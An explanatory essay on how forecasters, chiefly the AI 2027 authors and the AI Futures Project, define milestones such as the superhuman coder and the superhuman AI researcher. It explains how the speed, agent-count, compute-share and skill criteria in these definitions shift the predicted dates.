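# Superhuman AI researcher milestones: how forecasters define them and how the definitions affect predicted dates

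## How AI research is done and why forecasters name milestones in it

A superhuman AI researcher is a hypothetical AI system that could do the job of the best human AI researcher, only faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run a great many at once. Forecasters needed descriptions of future AI systems exact enough to put a date on, so they defined a short series of milestones, including this one. The best-known series appeared in April 2025 with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from useful programming assistant to far beyond human ability within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote most of the scenario with part-time help from Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander redrafted it to make it more engaging, as Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026.

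The series describes AI by the jobs it could take over inside an AI company, so readers need to know roughly what people there do to understand it.

### One cycle of research

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. She first has to decide whether to test this idea ahead of her others. Then someone writes the code, prepares the data and fixes the bugs. The experiment runs for hours or weeks on specialised chips that others in the company also want to use. Someone then decides from the results whether the gain is real, whether it would hold in a much larger model, and what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into similar stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes coding), running them, and analysing the results.

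Many such cycles overlap. Kokotajlo and Lifland's (2025) *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanies AI 2027, sketches a typical month. One big training run uses some of the chips, and teams of researchers share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller warm-up runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that do well in these runs move on to larger tests, and the best go into the big run. While one team writes code or studies its latest results, the chips run another team's experiments.

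Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this work into experiment implementation, which is coding, running and monitoring experiments, and experiment selection, which is having ideas, ranking them and working out what the results imply. They expect AI to master implementation first, because coding data is plentiful and because it is easier to tell whether code works than whether a research idea is good. The researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) also thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas.

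Skill at selection is called research taste. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, which replaced the original forecasts in December 2025, uses the term to cover setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Lifland told AXRP that five times better taste means getting five times as much value from the same amount of experimental computing.

The split already fits how the companies work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers what they have disclosed about their own use of AI. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges, while people there and at OpenAI still set the higher-level directions. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role left for a human was setting the direction. These disclosures are voluntary and self-reported,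 and the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure its share of the work. Still, they suggest that implementation is being automated first, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected.

Engineering and research taste overlap, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland say a realistic picture of research is "fractal", with big loops made of smaller loops, and an engineer who decides which quick test to run next also uses a little taste. They gave a 15% chance that the first AI to match the best coders would also match the best researchers, partly because the two jobs may draw on the same underlying skills.

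### Scarce compute and the pace of progress

Processing power, or compute, has three uses in AI research. Training turns out the models that a company means to release. Experiments test ideas, mostly at smaller scale. The third use is newer: running the AI systems that do research work themselves, writing the code and watching over the runs. (Companies also spend compute on serving customers. At OpenAI in 2025 that took roughly half of the total, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).)

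In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares at Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's typical month, by contrast, most of the compute goes to the big training run. The estimates cover only three companies and measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

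It is harder to say how much compute goes to AI workers, because the companies don't publish how they divide it. All three uses draw on the same chips, so a chip running an AI researcher can't run that researcher's experiment at the same time. The AI 2027 definitions therefore limit the workers' share of compute.

Scarce compute is also why research doesn't speed up as much as its workers do. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a case in which coding is about 100 times faster than today. Experiments would still take time to run, and people would still have to discuss the results and choose the next test, so research as a whole would speed up far less.

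They measure the overall effect with the progress multiplier. Suppose two leading AI companies are identical except that one may not use AI in its research, and neither adds much compute. If the company without AI needs five weeks to improve its algorithms as much as the other does in one, the multiplier is 5. "Algorithms" here means everything that gets more capability out of the same computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in training compute, which the multiplier leaves out, so a multiplier of 5 does not make AI as a whole advance five times as fast. The AI Futures Project now calls the same quantity "AI R&D uplift", which can be confusing because "uplift" is also the usual word for the extra output that individual engineers get from AI tools.

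A count of AI workers can refer to copies or to agents. A copy is a single running instance of a model. An agent is a worker, and one agent may need several copies running at once to finish its tasks at the required speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland's imagined company of 2027 runs 200,000 copies. They treat these as equivalent to 50,000 very fast agents, or four copies per agent, so counting each copy as a worker would overstate the workforce fourfold.

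### Why forecast AI research rather than AGI

The more familiar target is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that can do almost everything, but there is no agreed definition beyond that. The AI Futures Project says it has "basically" abandoned the term for forecasting, and cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. The median date in that survey was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so respondents gave the later date to the achievement that looks easier. A forecast isn't much use if rephrasing the question can move it by 69 years. When the host of AXRP asked why anyone would expect superhuman AI in 2027, Lifland first asked which kind he meant, because the answer depended on the milestone.

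AI research is a narrower target, and a more consequential one than most, because automating it could bring forward every later AI system, including those that do other work, such as law. Lifland gave this as the reason his team forecast it first. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in the late summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They say the same idea is why many in the field believe AI will outdo all previous technological revolutions.

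The argument is that AI systems could enlarge the research workforce, which would then build better AI systems that enlarge it further. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, stress that this loop could move quickly if it ran through software alone, because a company can put an improved model to work almost at once, whereas better chips take years to build. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, the compute one leading developer has today could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

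Several things could slow this loop. Easy discoveries run out, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more regardless of its designers' skill. Chan, Winter and colleagues think the loop could overcome these frictions but call the evidence preliminary and mixed. Even a modest speed-up would shift the dates of everything that comes after it, so the choice of milestone doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved.

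AI research may also be among the first kinds of work to be automated, because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. A forecaster who tracks only when AI will be able to do all work could therefore miss the point at which the pace of AI progress changes.

### Counting tasks and describing workers

Before AI 2027, forecasters could already track this kind of automation by the share of tasks that AI can do. In a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated the increase in effective compute this would require. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms.

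Davidson's model includes the feedback loop. It divides research on chips and software into many tasks, and AI automates more of them as effective compute rises. The amount of research done depends on the share of tasks automated and on the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers. More research makes software more efficient, though each further gain takes more effort than the last. Effective compute is this efficiency multiplied by training compute, so it rises too, and AI can then automate more tasks. According to Scott Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten, Davidson estimated that going from 20% to 100% automation would take about three years.

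Task shares can rise gradually from one year to the next, so forecasters can extrapolate them. Epoch AI returned to the idea in 2026 with a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Such a list is hard to write and weight, and it needs updating because the job changes as AI takes over parts of it. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on measurement, expect that people might shift towards checking whether experiments were properly designed and run, a task that an earlier list would hardly have included.

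Defining a milestone as a type of worker avoids having to list the tasks in the job. An AI that can replace a company's best coder must handle whatever that coder handles, including work between tasks that a list would miss. Researchers can also at least guess how much faster their company would move if every colleague were as good as the best one, whereas to estimate the effect of automating 70% of tasks, they would need to know which 70%. The drawback is that an AI that surpasses people at nine parts of the job but fails at the tenth has not reached the milestone, however much of the work it already does.

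Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, written with the professional forecasters of FutureSearch, set out the first milestone and estimated its date. Kokotajlo and Lifland carried the series on from there:

- Superhuman coder (SC): does the coding part of AI research as well as the company's best coder, but much faster and in large numbers.
- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): meets the same standard in all of AI research, research taste included.
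- Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR): is further above the best human researcher than that person is above the company's median one, by a factor of two on a logarithmic scale.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Since coding is part of research, SC cannot come after SAR, though the two could arrive together. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced SC as its headline milestone with a less demanding one, the automated coder (AC).

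### Reading the forecasts

To predict when the first milestone would be reached, Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and compares their success with how long the same tasks take skilled people. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that the AI succeeds, on average, at 80% of the tasks that take such a person an hour. Because AI systems fail more often on longer tasks, requiring a higher success rate, or reliability, gives the same model a shorter horizon.

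Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. When Lifland recorded his interview in 2026, the latest 50% horizon was about 14 hours. The ratio between the two figures overstates the progress, because a model's 50% horizon is longer than its 80% horizon. For their forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic also required the AI to finish at least as quickly and cheaply as the human.

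Each forecast consists of a median and an 80% interval. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. There is a 10% chance that it arrives before the interval and a 10% chance that it arrives after. In April 2025, Lifland's median for SC was 2030, with an interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's was 2028 (2026 to 2040), and the three FutureSearch forecasters' combined median was 2033 (2027 to beyond 2050). None of these medians is 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication that median had moved later, though the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, its median falls after its peak, so one of the most likely years can come before the median.

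## Skill and breadth of expertise

Every milestone in the AI 2027 series compares an AI system with particular people doing particular work. How hard a milestone is to reach depends a good deal on who those people are and how much of their work the comparison covers.

### Which people the AI has to match

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's full definition, an AI system is a superhuman coder (SC) if a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 agents for each of its human researchers. On average, the agents must also complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. This speed requirement is the definition's only test of skill, because an agent has to be able to do the top coder's tasks to finish them in a thirtieth of the time.

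The superhuman coder (SC) definition covers only coding tasks, meaning "experiment implementation but not ideation/prioritization", so an AI can qualify with little research taste. The forecasters still expected the first SC to have some. Lifland and Jurkovic expected at least the taste of the median researcher at a leading AI company, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's central guess is the 25th percentile. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that even at the 25th percentile, an SC working without people would probably be worth more than the median researcher, because its engineering skill would make up for its weaker taste.

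The human comparison group differs slightly between texts. Lifland and Jurkovic compare the AI with the company's "best engineer" and count its agents against research engineers rather than all researchers. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a looser version, in which a company should be indifferent between the SC and the human coding workforce with everyone copied 30 times and sped up 30-fold. This workforce includes mediocre coders, so the bar is lower than matching many copies of the top coder. He was speaking informally, and the written definition is the better guide. Still, two forecasters could both use the term "superhuman coder" with rather different workforces in mind.

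A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does "the job of the best human AI researcher", with the same 30-fold requirements, but research taste now counts too. Kokotajlo and Lifland make clear elsewhere that they mean the best researcher at a single company, though the definition doesn't specify this.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project revised this milestone. A SAR must now match the research taste of a human staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher and, separately, be able to automate all of the company's coding. It no longer has to match researchers who are 30 times as fast and as numerous. Under the earlier wording, exceptional coding could in principle make up for somewhat weaker taste, because the agent only had to do the whole job well on average.

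### How far above the best researcher

To qualify as a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), an AI has to be "vastly better than the best human researchers". Kokotajlo and Lifland define "vastly" to mean that the SIAR's lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, measured on a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on this scale represent equal multiplications.

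Suppose the best researcher's work is worth k times the median researcher's. On a log scale, the best researcher is log k above the median, and the SIAR is twice that distance, 2 log k, above the best. A SIAR's work is therefore worth k² times the best researcher's, or k³ times the median researcher's. The formula concerns only skill because SARs and SIARs have to meet the same requirements for speed and numbers.

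To estimate k, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends between November 2024 and March 2025, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing any answers. The median answer was 6.25, although they write "~6.5x" in one passage. The median for research taste alone, excluding engineering, was 3.25.

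The forecasters use the taste figure in the formula because, once AI can do all the engineering quickly, the rest of the work may limit progress. Squaring 3.25 gives about 10.6, which they round to 10, so a SIAR would be roughly ten times as good as the best human researcher.

The definition also contains a gloss that implies a different value. It puts the AI "2 doublings more above the top researcher" than the top researcher is above the median. Two doublings multiply by 4, so on a literal reading the SIAR is worth 4k times the best researcher, and 4k equals k² only when k is 4. The authors guessed that k was 4 before the survey, which might explain the phrase. Their arithmetic uses k², so that is presumably what they meant.

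The choice of k matters more than the stray phrase. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman's critique of the scenario, guessed that the median employee of an AI company is ten times worse than the best at getting value out of compute. With that figure, the same formula gives 100.

| k (best researcher relative to median) | Source of the figure | SIAR relative to best researcher, using k² | Using "2 doublings" (4k) |
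|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, taste only | 10.6 | 13 |
| 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess before the survey | 16 | 16 |
| 6.25 | Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, all skills | 39 | 25 |
| 10 | Commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, use of compute | 100 | 40 |

A survey of eight friends can't establish which row is right. The survey question also doesn't quite match the definition, which concerns only the value of the labour. Respondents were asked how fast a company's research would go, which depends on compute as well as people. If scarce compute would hold back a company full of excellent researchers, their answers probably understate k.

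The AI Futures Project's December 2025 version measures the gap in standard deviations instead, a unit of distance from the middle of a group. It considers how rare the AI's skill would be among an unlimited number of researchers drawn from whatever process produced the company's present staff, for example by recruiting on parallel Earths. The SIAR has to be twice as far above the best researcher as the best researcher is above the median. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, which about one person in 740 is, the SIAR is 9 above it, which about one person in nine billion billion would be. This version gets rid of the doublings, and it agrees with k² as long as each standard deviation multiplies a researcher's worth by the same factor.

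Research skill may not go that high, but Kokotajlo and Lifland argue from the spread of human ability that it does. They think the median researcher at a leading company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and they see no sign of a ceiling near the top. They suggest that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, someone on one of them would have about ten times the taste of today's best researcher and would need a tenth of the experimental resources to make the same progress. That person would be roughly a SIAR. They call this highly speculative. Even if they are right, this would show only that such a mind is possible, and building one could still be very hard.

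Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) begins "Roughly, an SAR but for every cognitive task", but the full definition also requires the SIAR's margin. The AI must be twice as far above the best professional as that person is above the median professional. An ASI doesn't have to be faster and cheaper than people at every task.

ASI also has a different comparison group. Its best and median professionals come from the whole field, whereas those for SAR and SIAR come from one company. This raises the bar a great deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median machine learning professional is slightly better than the worst researcher at a leading AI company. If we assume for simplicity that the two are equal, and that the company's worst researcher is as far below its median as its best is above, the gap between median and best is k² across the field, compared with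 k within the company. An AI that exceeds the best human by twice the field's gap is k⁴ times as good as that human, which is over 100 when k is 3.25, compared with about 10 for a SIAR.

On those assumptions, moving the comparison from the company to the field is as big a jump as going from SAR to SIAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate slightly less, and they doubt that the company's worst researcher is that far behind, because companies don't hire below a certain level. They add only about half a jump for extending the AI's skill from AI research to all other cognitive work. So in their estimate, changing the comparison group accounts for more of the distance from SIAR to ASI than adding all the other professions does.

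The AI Futures Project has since replaced the actual median professional with a hypothetical one, the person who would be the median if everyone who took the SATs (the American university admission tests) had trained for the profession. With the actual median, the bar for ASI would vary between professions depending on their size and how competent their members are.

### Broad expertise and shared blind spots

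Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of a SAR requires "enough diversity of expertise" to match other top researchers with complementary skills. An AI that matched the company's best researcher at designing model architectures but knew very little about training data wouldn't qualify. Their definition of SC has an equivalent clause for other top coders. Lifland and Jurkovic instead require the AI to handle coding tasks in "any human researchers' area of expertise", which could include specialist code that none of the top coders works on. Kokotajlo and Lifland also use this wording later in their own forecast, so they probably saw little difference between the two wordings.

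The clause excludes an AI that is brilliant in only one narrow area. But the AI has to match those other experts "on average", so it could be worse at a few things if it were better at others. The definition also doesn't require a single model to have all the expertise, so a set of specialised models working together could presumably qualify.

Thousands of copies of an AI could still make the same mistakes despite this breadth, which Kokotajlo and Lifland treat as a separate problem. A human engineer who is stuck can ask a colleague for a fresh perspective, but an AI agent's colleagues would mostly be copies of itself, though it could still ask people. Kokotajlo and Lifland conclude that raising every researcher to the level of the best would be better than replacing everyone with copies of the best, because any one researcher has weaknesses that others lack. They therefore lower their estimate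 of how much the AI workforce would speed up research, but leave the milestone unchanged.

Copies of one AI researcher might be worth less than the same number of different researchers, because copies can share blind spots. Suppose a reviewer misses one experimental flaw in ten. Adding a second reviewer who is equally careful but makes unrelated mistakes reduces the misses to one in a hundred. Adding copies with exactly the same blind spots leaves the rate at one in ten, even with a thousand of them. Real copies should do better than this worst case, because separate runs of the same model can produce different answers.

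For the same reason, there is a limit to what a company gains by having several copies of an AI attempt a task and keeping the best result, Kokotajlo and Lifland's simplest example of an agent that uses more than one copy. Extra attempts help with random mistakes but not with an error that every copy makes, which a copy choosing the best result may also miss.

The similarity of AI outputs is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used open-ended requests from real users to examine similarity both among one model's answers and between different models' answers. If different models tend to give the same answers, a company that mixes several models to avoid shared blind spots would benefit less. In the paper's best-known example, models asked to write a metaphor about time produced answers that reportedly fell into just two clusters.

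In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three of the original paper's main results. They looked for the two clusters using visualisation, spectral analysis and a clustering algorithm, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The results from all four methods contradicted the two-cluster description.

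Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and two answers to one question will nearly always be more alike than answers to different questions. They attribute much of the reported sameness to this, though some effect remained, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* had concluded that the remedy would have to come from training.

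If prompts can make answers more varied, a company could tell copies of an AI researcher to approach a problem from different directions. This is mildly encouraging, but two copies could write quite different metaphors and still overlook the same bug in an experiment. A more direct test would be to plant flaws in real experiments and count how often separate copies miss the same ones. To test research taste, one could compare the range of ideas from a group of AI research agents with the range from an equally large group of people.

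The AI Futures Project's revised definition of SAR partly accounts for this problem. A human staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher would presumably still include people who think in different ways. If AI researchers lost a lot by thinking alike, they would have to be better in some other way to match that staff.

### How much of the work counts as AI research

Newman's critique of AI 2027 started from a narrow reading of the job. He took a superhuman AI researcher to be superhuman at what people with the title "AI researcher" do. Making a better model also involves other people and other work, so he expected progress to stall on whatever the AI couldn't speed up. (This is Amdahl's law, which gave his essay its title: the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how fast the whole can go.)

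Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who did not co-write the scenario, replied that each milestone depends on the AI's weakest relevant ability. An SC has to outdo all research engineers at all pure engineering tasks, and a SAR has to outdo all human researchers, "which must include whatever task would otherwise bottleneck". Newman accepted this reading in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, and noted that comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland appeared to support it.

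The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is a very broad milestone. Greenblatt's sense was that a SAR has to be better than people at "basically everything except vision", which Newman wrote in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that he would never have guessed. Greenblatt then softened the claim, saying that a SAR would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything other than vision and beat them at the more central parts of AI research. On that view, SAR would arrive at about the same time as TED-AI, the AI Futures Project's milestone for matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

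Newman asked for a list of activities that do and don't count. Lifland answered that the milestones should cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AI better at AI research. He was inclined to leave out work that other people do. The main example he could think of was data collection, which he thought forecasters should treat separately. He hadn't put much effort into drawing this boundary. Early in the scenario's development, he had spent a lot of time on the sub-tasks of AI research and found this less useful than thinking at a higher level.

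In his follow-up, Newman was not satisfied with the existing lists of tasks in AI research. Epoch AI's list, which Lifland had recommended, centres on the cycle of forming an idea, running an experiment and analysing the result. Newman pointed to other work, such as writing new evaluations, cleaning data, hiring people to produce or check it, and building simulated training environments. Some subjects, such as health care, would probably need their own experts for this work. He has never worked at an AI company and admitted to some "vigorous handwaving" here, so he asked for someone with inside knowledge to document the whole process.

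A list of the activities that count as AI research matters mainly if AI abilities improve unevenly, because one neglected activity could then delay the milestone by years. If abilities improve more or less together, an AI that masters the core of research will soon handle the work around it, and which activities the definition includes will hardly affect the date.

Lifland expects fairly even progress for several reasons. Research requires the AI to pursue long projects in many situations, and he thinks the skills for doing that would transfer to other kinds of work. An AI that learned from less data than people need could also pick up missing knowledge quickly. He considers research taste the key skill and thinks it carries over fairly well from one area to another. A reader complained that AI 2027 said too little about how skill at AI research would spread to other fields. Lifland agreed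 that the forecast didn't justify this step thoroughly and said the team hadn't got around to it.

He also doubts that coding will be much easier to automate than other work once the tasks get long. A program can check whether a few hours of coding produced the right output, but a project that takes people months has few intermediate results that a program can check, and its goals are often vague. Training an AI for such projects therefore poses many of the same difficulties as training it for research.

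Newman concluded from this that if long coding projects require so much judgement, an SC would itself be close to artificial general intelligence, and people would have to build it without an SC to help them. Lifland hadn't stressed this point. Newman withdrew his claim that bottlenecks would limit progress after each milestone, but said he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach. Under the broad definition, AI has to master the awkward tasks before the milestone, when less AI help is available, instead of afterwards.

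I think this is the right way to see the trade-off, though it doesn't tell us how long the awkward tasks will take.

 

Newman still doubts that success on benchmarks carries over to messy work. The benchmarks behind the AI 2027 forecasts consist mostly of tidy, self-contained tasks with clear scores, and he sees a persistent gap between how well AI does on them and how useful it is in practice. AI could have an 80% success rate on coding tasks and still be improving slowly on an important class of problems. Lifland replied that the timelines forecast already discusses these gaps.

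### From the best coder to the best researcher

A superhuman coder (SC) that isn't yet a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) falls short in research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four cases for how hard closing that gap would be. For each, they estimate how many years human researchers would take with no help from the SC and no increase in training compute. These estimates measure difficulty, and the calendar time would be shorter if AI helped.

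In the first case, to which they give a 15% chance, the first SC is already a SAR or very close to one. Forecasters have a poor record of guessing which skills will be hard for machines. The standard example is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy can be very hard for machines, and vice versa. Training on coding might also directly improve research skills. Or perhaps great engineers and great scientists differ mainly in what they know, and share the same habits of planning and noticing when they are stuck.

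In the next two cases, which add up to 55%, the SC lacks research skills because its training never taught them. The company then has to build training environments that teach them. In one, an AI might manage a team of SCs that has to replicate a paper or improve on the best existing result. In another, it might predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it. Or, if its training data stopped six months ago, it might name the most promising breakthroughs since then.

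Many of these tasks are hard to train for because they have no clear right answer. The same is true of some things an SC must already do, such as writing clean, secure code that does what the scientist in charge intended. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the training methods that worked for those tasks might work for research with some adjustment.

They split this 55% by how much compute it takes to train the missing skills. They give a 25% chance that it takes no more than training the SC did. The remaining work would be designing, building and testing the environments, which they think would take people about two years (80% interval: 1 to 4). They give a 30% chance that it takes substantially more compute, for instance because the AI has to practise on large team projects that last for years of simulated working time, whereas an SC needed only months. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers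 would have to wait for better algorithms to reduce the compute needed. They estimate that this would take about five years (2 to 15).

The remaining 30% is for the case where engineering can't close the gap and someone has to discover a new method. Scientists may need to learn from very few examples in a way that engineers don't, and this ability may depend more on a model's architecture and learning algorithm than on its training environments. Code is also easier to check than research, which may reflect a deep difference between the two. Kokotajlo and Lifland again estimate about five years (2 to 15). They expect years rather than decades because AI researchers have overcome similar barriers before. Their example is the progress in game-playing AI from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, which they say took about a decade.

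The combined estimate across the cases is a 15% chance of no gap and otherwise a median of four years of human-only work, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years. These figures are judgements, and no data support the percentages for the individual cases.

They also depend on the assumption that SC arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that most barriers that could block SAR in 2027 would also block SC, so those barriers have probably been overcome if SC has arrived. Lifland's point about long coding projects has a similar effect. If such projects are nearly as hard to check as research, an AI that can do them has already overcome much of what separates an SC from a SAR, but the SC should take longer to build. A forecaster who thinks companies could reach SC mainly by training on code that programs can check should expect SC sooner, and should give more than a 30% probability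 to research taste needing a new method.

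## Speed, number of agents and the compute they may use

An AI as skilled as a company's best coder could still fall well short of a superhuman coder (SC). If it worked at human speed, and each agent needed so many chips that the company could run only a few dozen, the company would have gained little more than a few dozen excellent employees. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude such systems by requiring that the company be able to run 30 agents per human researcher, each at 30 times human speed, with 5% of its compute.

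### Thirty times the speed

Speed here means how soon a task gets done, so an agent can qualify without writing or "thinking" 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. It could type ten times as fast and waste a third as much effort on false starts, or it could run several copies of itself at once.

At 30 times the speed, a job that fills the top coder's eight-hour day has to take 16 minutes. For longer jobs, it matters whether the speedup applies to calendar time or working hours, because AI agents don't sleep. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that they remembered this only after making one of their estimates, and that agents working around the clock are arguably 60 or 100 times as fast as people. If a project takes a coder six months, a thirtieth of the calendar time is six days. But six months contain only about 1,000 working hours, and a thirtieth of those is 33 hours, which is less than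 a day and a half for an agent working nonstop. Lifland and Jurkovic measure all times in working hours, which suggests that the stricter limit applies.

Time spent waiting for experiments to run doesn't count toward the speed requirement. Suppose the top coder spends eight hours writing an experiment that then runs for ten. A superhuman coder (SC) writes it in 16 minutes, but the run still takes ten hours, so the whole job goes less than twice as fast. The SC still meets the requirement because it wrote the experiment 30 times as fast.

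### Thirty agents per researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland base the number of agents the company must be able to run on their 2025 projection of how many researchers it would have if nobody automated any research. Without this rule, a company could reach the milestone by firing researchers instead of improving its AI, since dismissing half of them would halve the number of agents it needed. Hiring more slowly because AI was already doing some of the work would also lower that number.

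Lifland and Jurkovic count only research engineers, which lowers the number of agents required. A company with 1,000 researchers, 400 of them engineers, would need to run 30,000 agents on 5% of its compute if all its researchers counted, but 12,000 if only the engineers did. An AI that used two and a half times as many chips per agent as the broader count allows could therefore qualify only under Lifland and Jurkovic's wording.

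### Five per cent of the compute

The definition limits compute instead of setting a price. The limit comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, which projects how a leading AI company would divide its chips. Dean projects that running AI research workers would take 1% of them in 2024, 3% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 6% throughout 2027. The 5% in the definition is roughly the share he expected companies to be using when the first SC arrived. He didn't expect the share to go much higher, because the company would then have plenty of labour and too few chips for experiments. He projects that the share for experiments would rise from 4% in 2024 to 35% by the end of 2027. He calls this part of his forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast".

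The company has still reached the milestone if it gives its AI workers 20% of its chips, as long as 5% would have been enough.

A percentage also makes the milestone easier to reach for a company with more chips. Dean measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. He projects that the leading company will use an average of 1 million in 2025 and between 7 and 15 million over the course of 2027. If an agent takes ten H100e, 5% of 1 million runs 5,000 agents, while 5% of 10 million runs 50,000. An AI that didn't improve could therefore miss the milestone in 2025 and meet it in 2027 because its owner had bought more chips, if the projected staff grew more slowly than the compute. A rival with the same model and staff but a tenth of the chips wouldn't have an SC.

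### The 50,000-agent example

In their scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland give the fictional leading company about 10 million H100e in 2027, with 5% of them, or 500,000, used for its AI workers. They think this would run 200,000 copies of the model, at 2.5 H100e per copy, with each copy producing about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second.

At four copies per agent, this workforce equals 50,000 agents, each using ten H100e and finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland also say that 50,000 is about 30 times the number of researchers they expect the company to have, which implies about 1,700 human researchers.

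The conversion from copies to agents is the least certain step. Dean equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that humans think at about ten words per second. At a typical three-quarters of a word per token, 400 tokens per second is 300 words per second, or 30 times human speed, so a single copy would already think fast enough. The other three copies are presumably used for things like trying a problem several ways and keeping the best result, and the number of copies per agent could easily be one or ten instead.

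The example also shows how cheap an SC has to be. Dean projects that the leading company will spend about $100 billion on compute in 2027. Five percent of that is $5 billion, or $100,000 a year for each of the 50,000 agents. Because each agent does the work of at least 30 top coders, a year of top-level coding would cost the company about $3,000.

Dean's own figures for early 2027 are 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on about 400,000 H100e. That is roughly 170 tokens per second per H100e, close to the 160 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's example. Dean differs from them mainly in how he divides that output between speed and number of copies. For the end of 2027, he has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, partly because he expects equally capable models to be much smaller by then.

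Companies may have fewer chips than the example supposes. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power that the company had about 1.7 million H100e. At ten H100e per agent, 5% of that would run 8,500 agents, enough for a staff of only about 280 researchers.

H100e is an imperfect unit because it measures processing power, while the speed at which a chip can run a large model depends heavily on its memory. Two companies with equal H100e could therefore run quite different numbers of agents. Dean switches to memory bandwidth for this part of his forecast, and assumes that the company will have designed its own chips with twice the bandwidth per H100e. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that compares chips on processing power, memory and communication between chips.

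### Why speed is worth more than numbers

Thirty times as many workers, each 30 times as fast, will finish 900 times as many tasks in a week. But 900 times as many workers at ordinary speed would be less useful, because much of the work in a project depends on earlier work.

An agent working 30 times as fast as a human engineer would finish a 30-week software project in one week. Thirty agents working at human speed could match this only if they could divide the project into 30 independent parts and spend no time coordinating. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite the saying that nine women can't make a baby in a month. If the work is instead 30 separate jobs, the fast agent can do them one after another and finish as soon as the 30 slower agents would.

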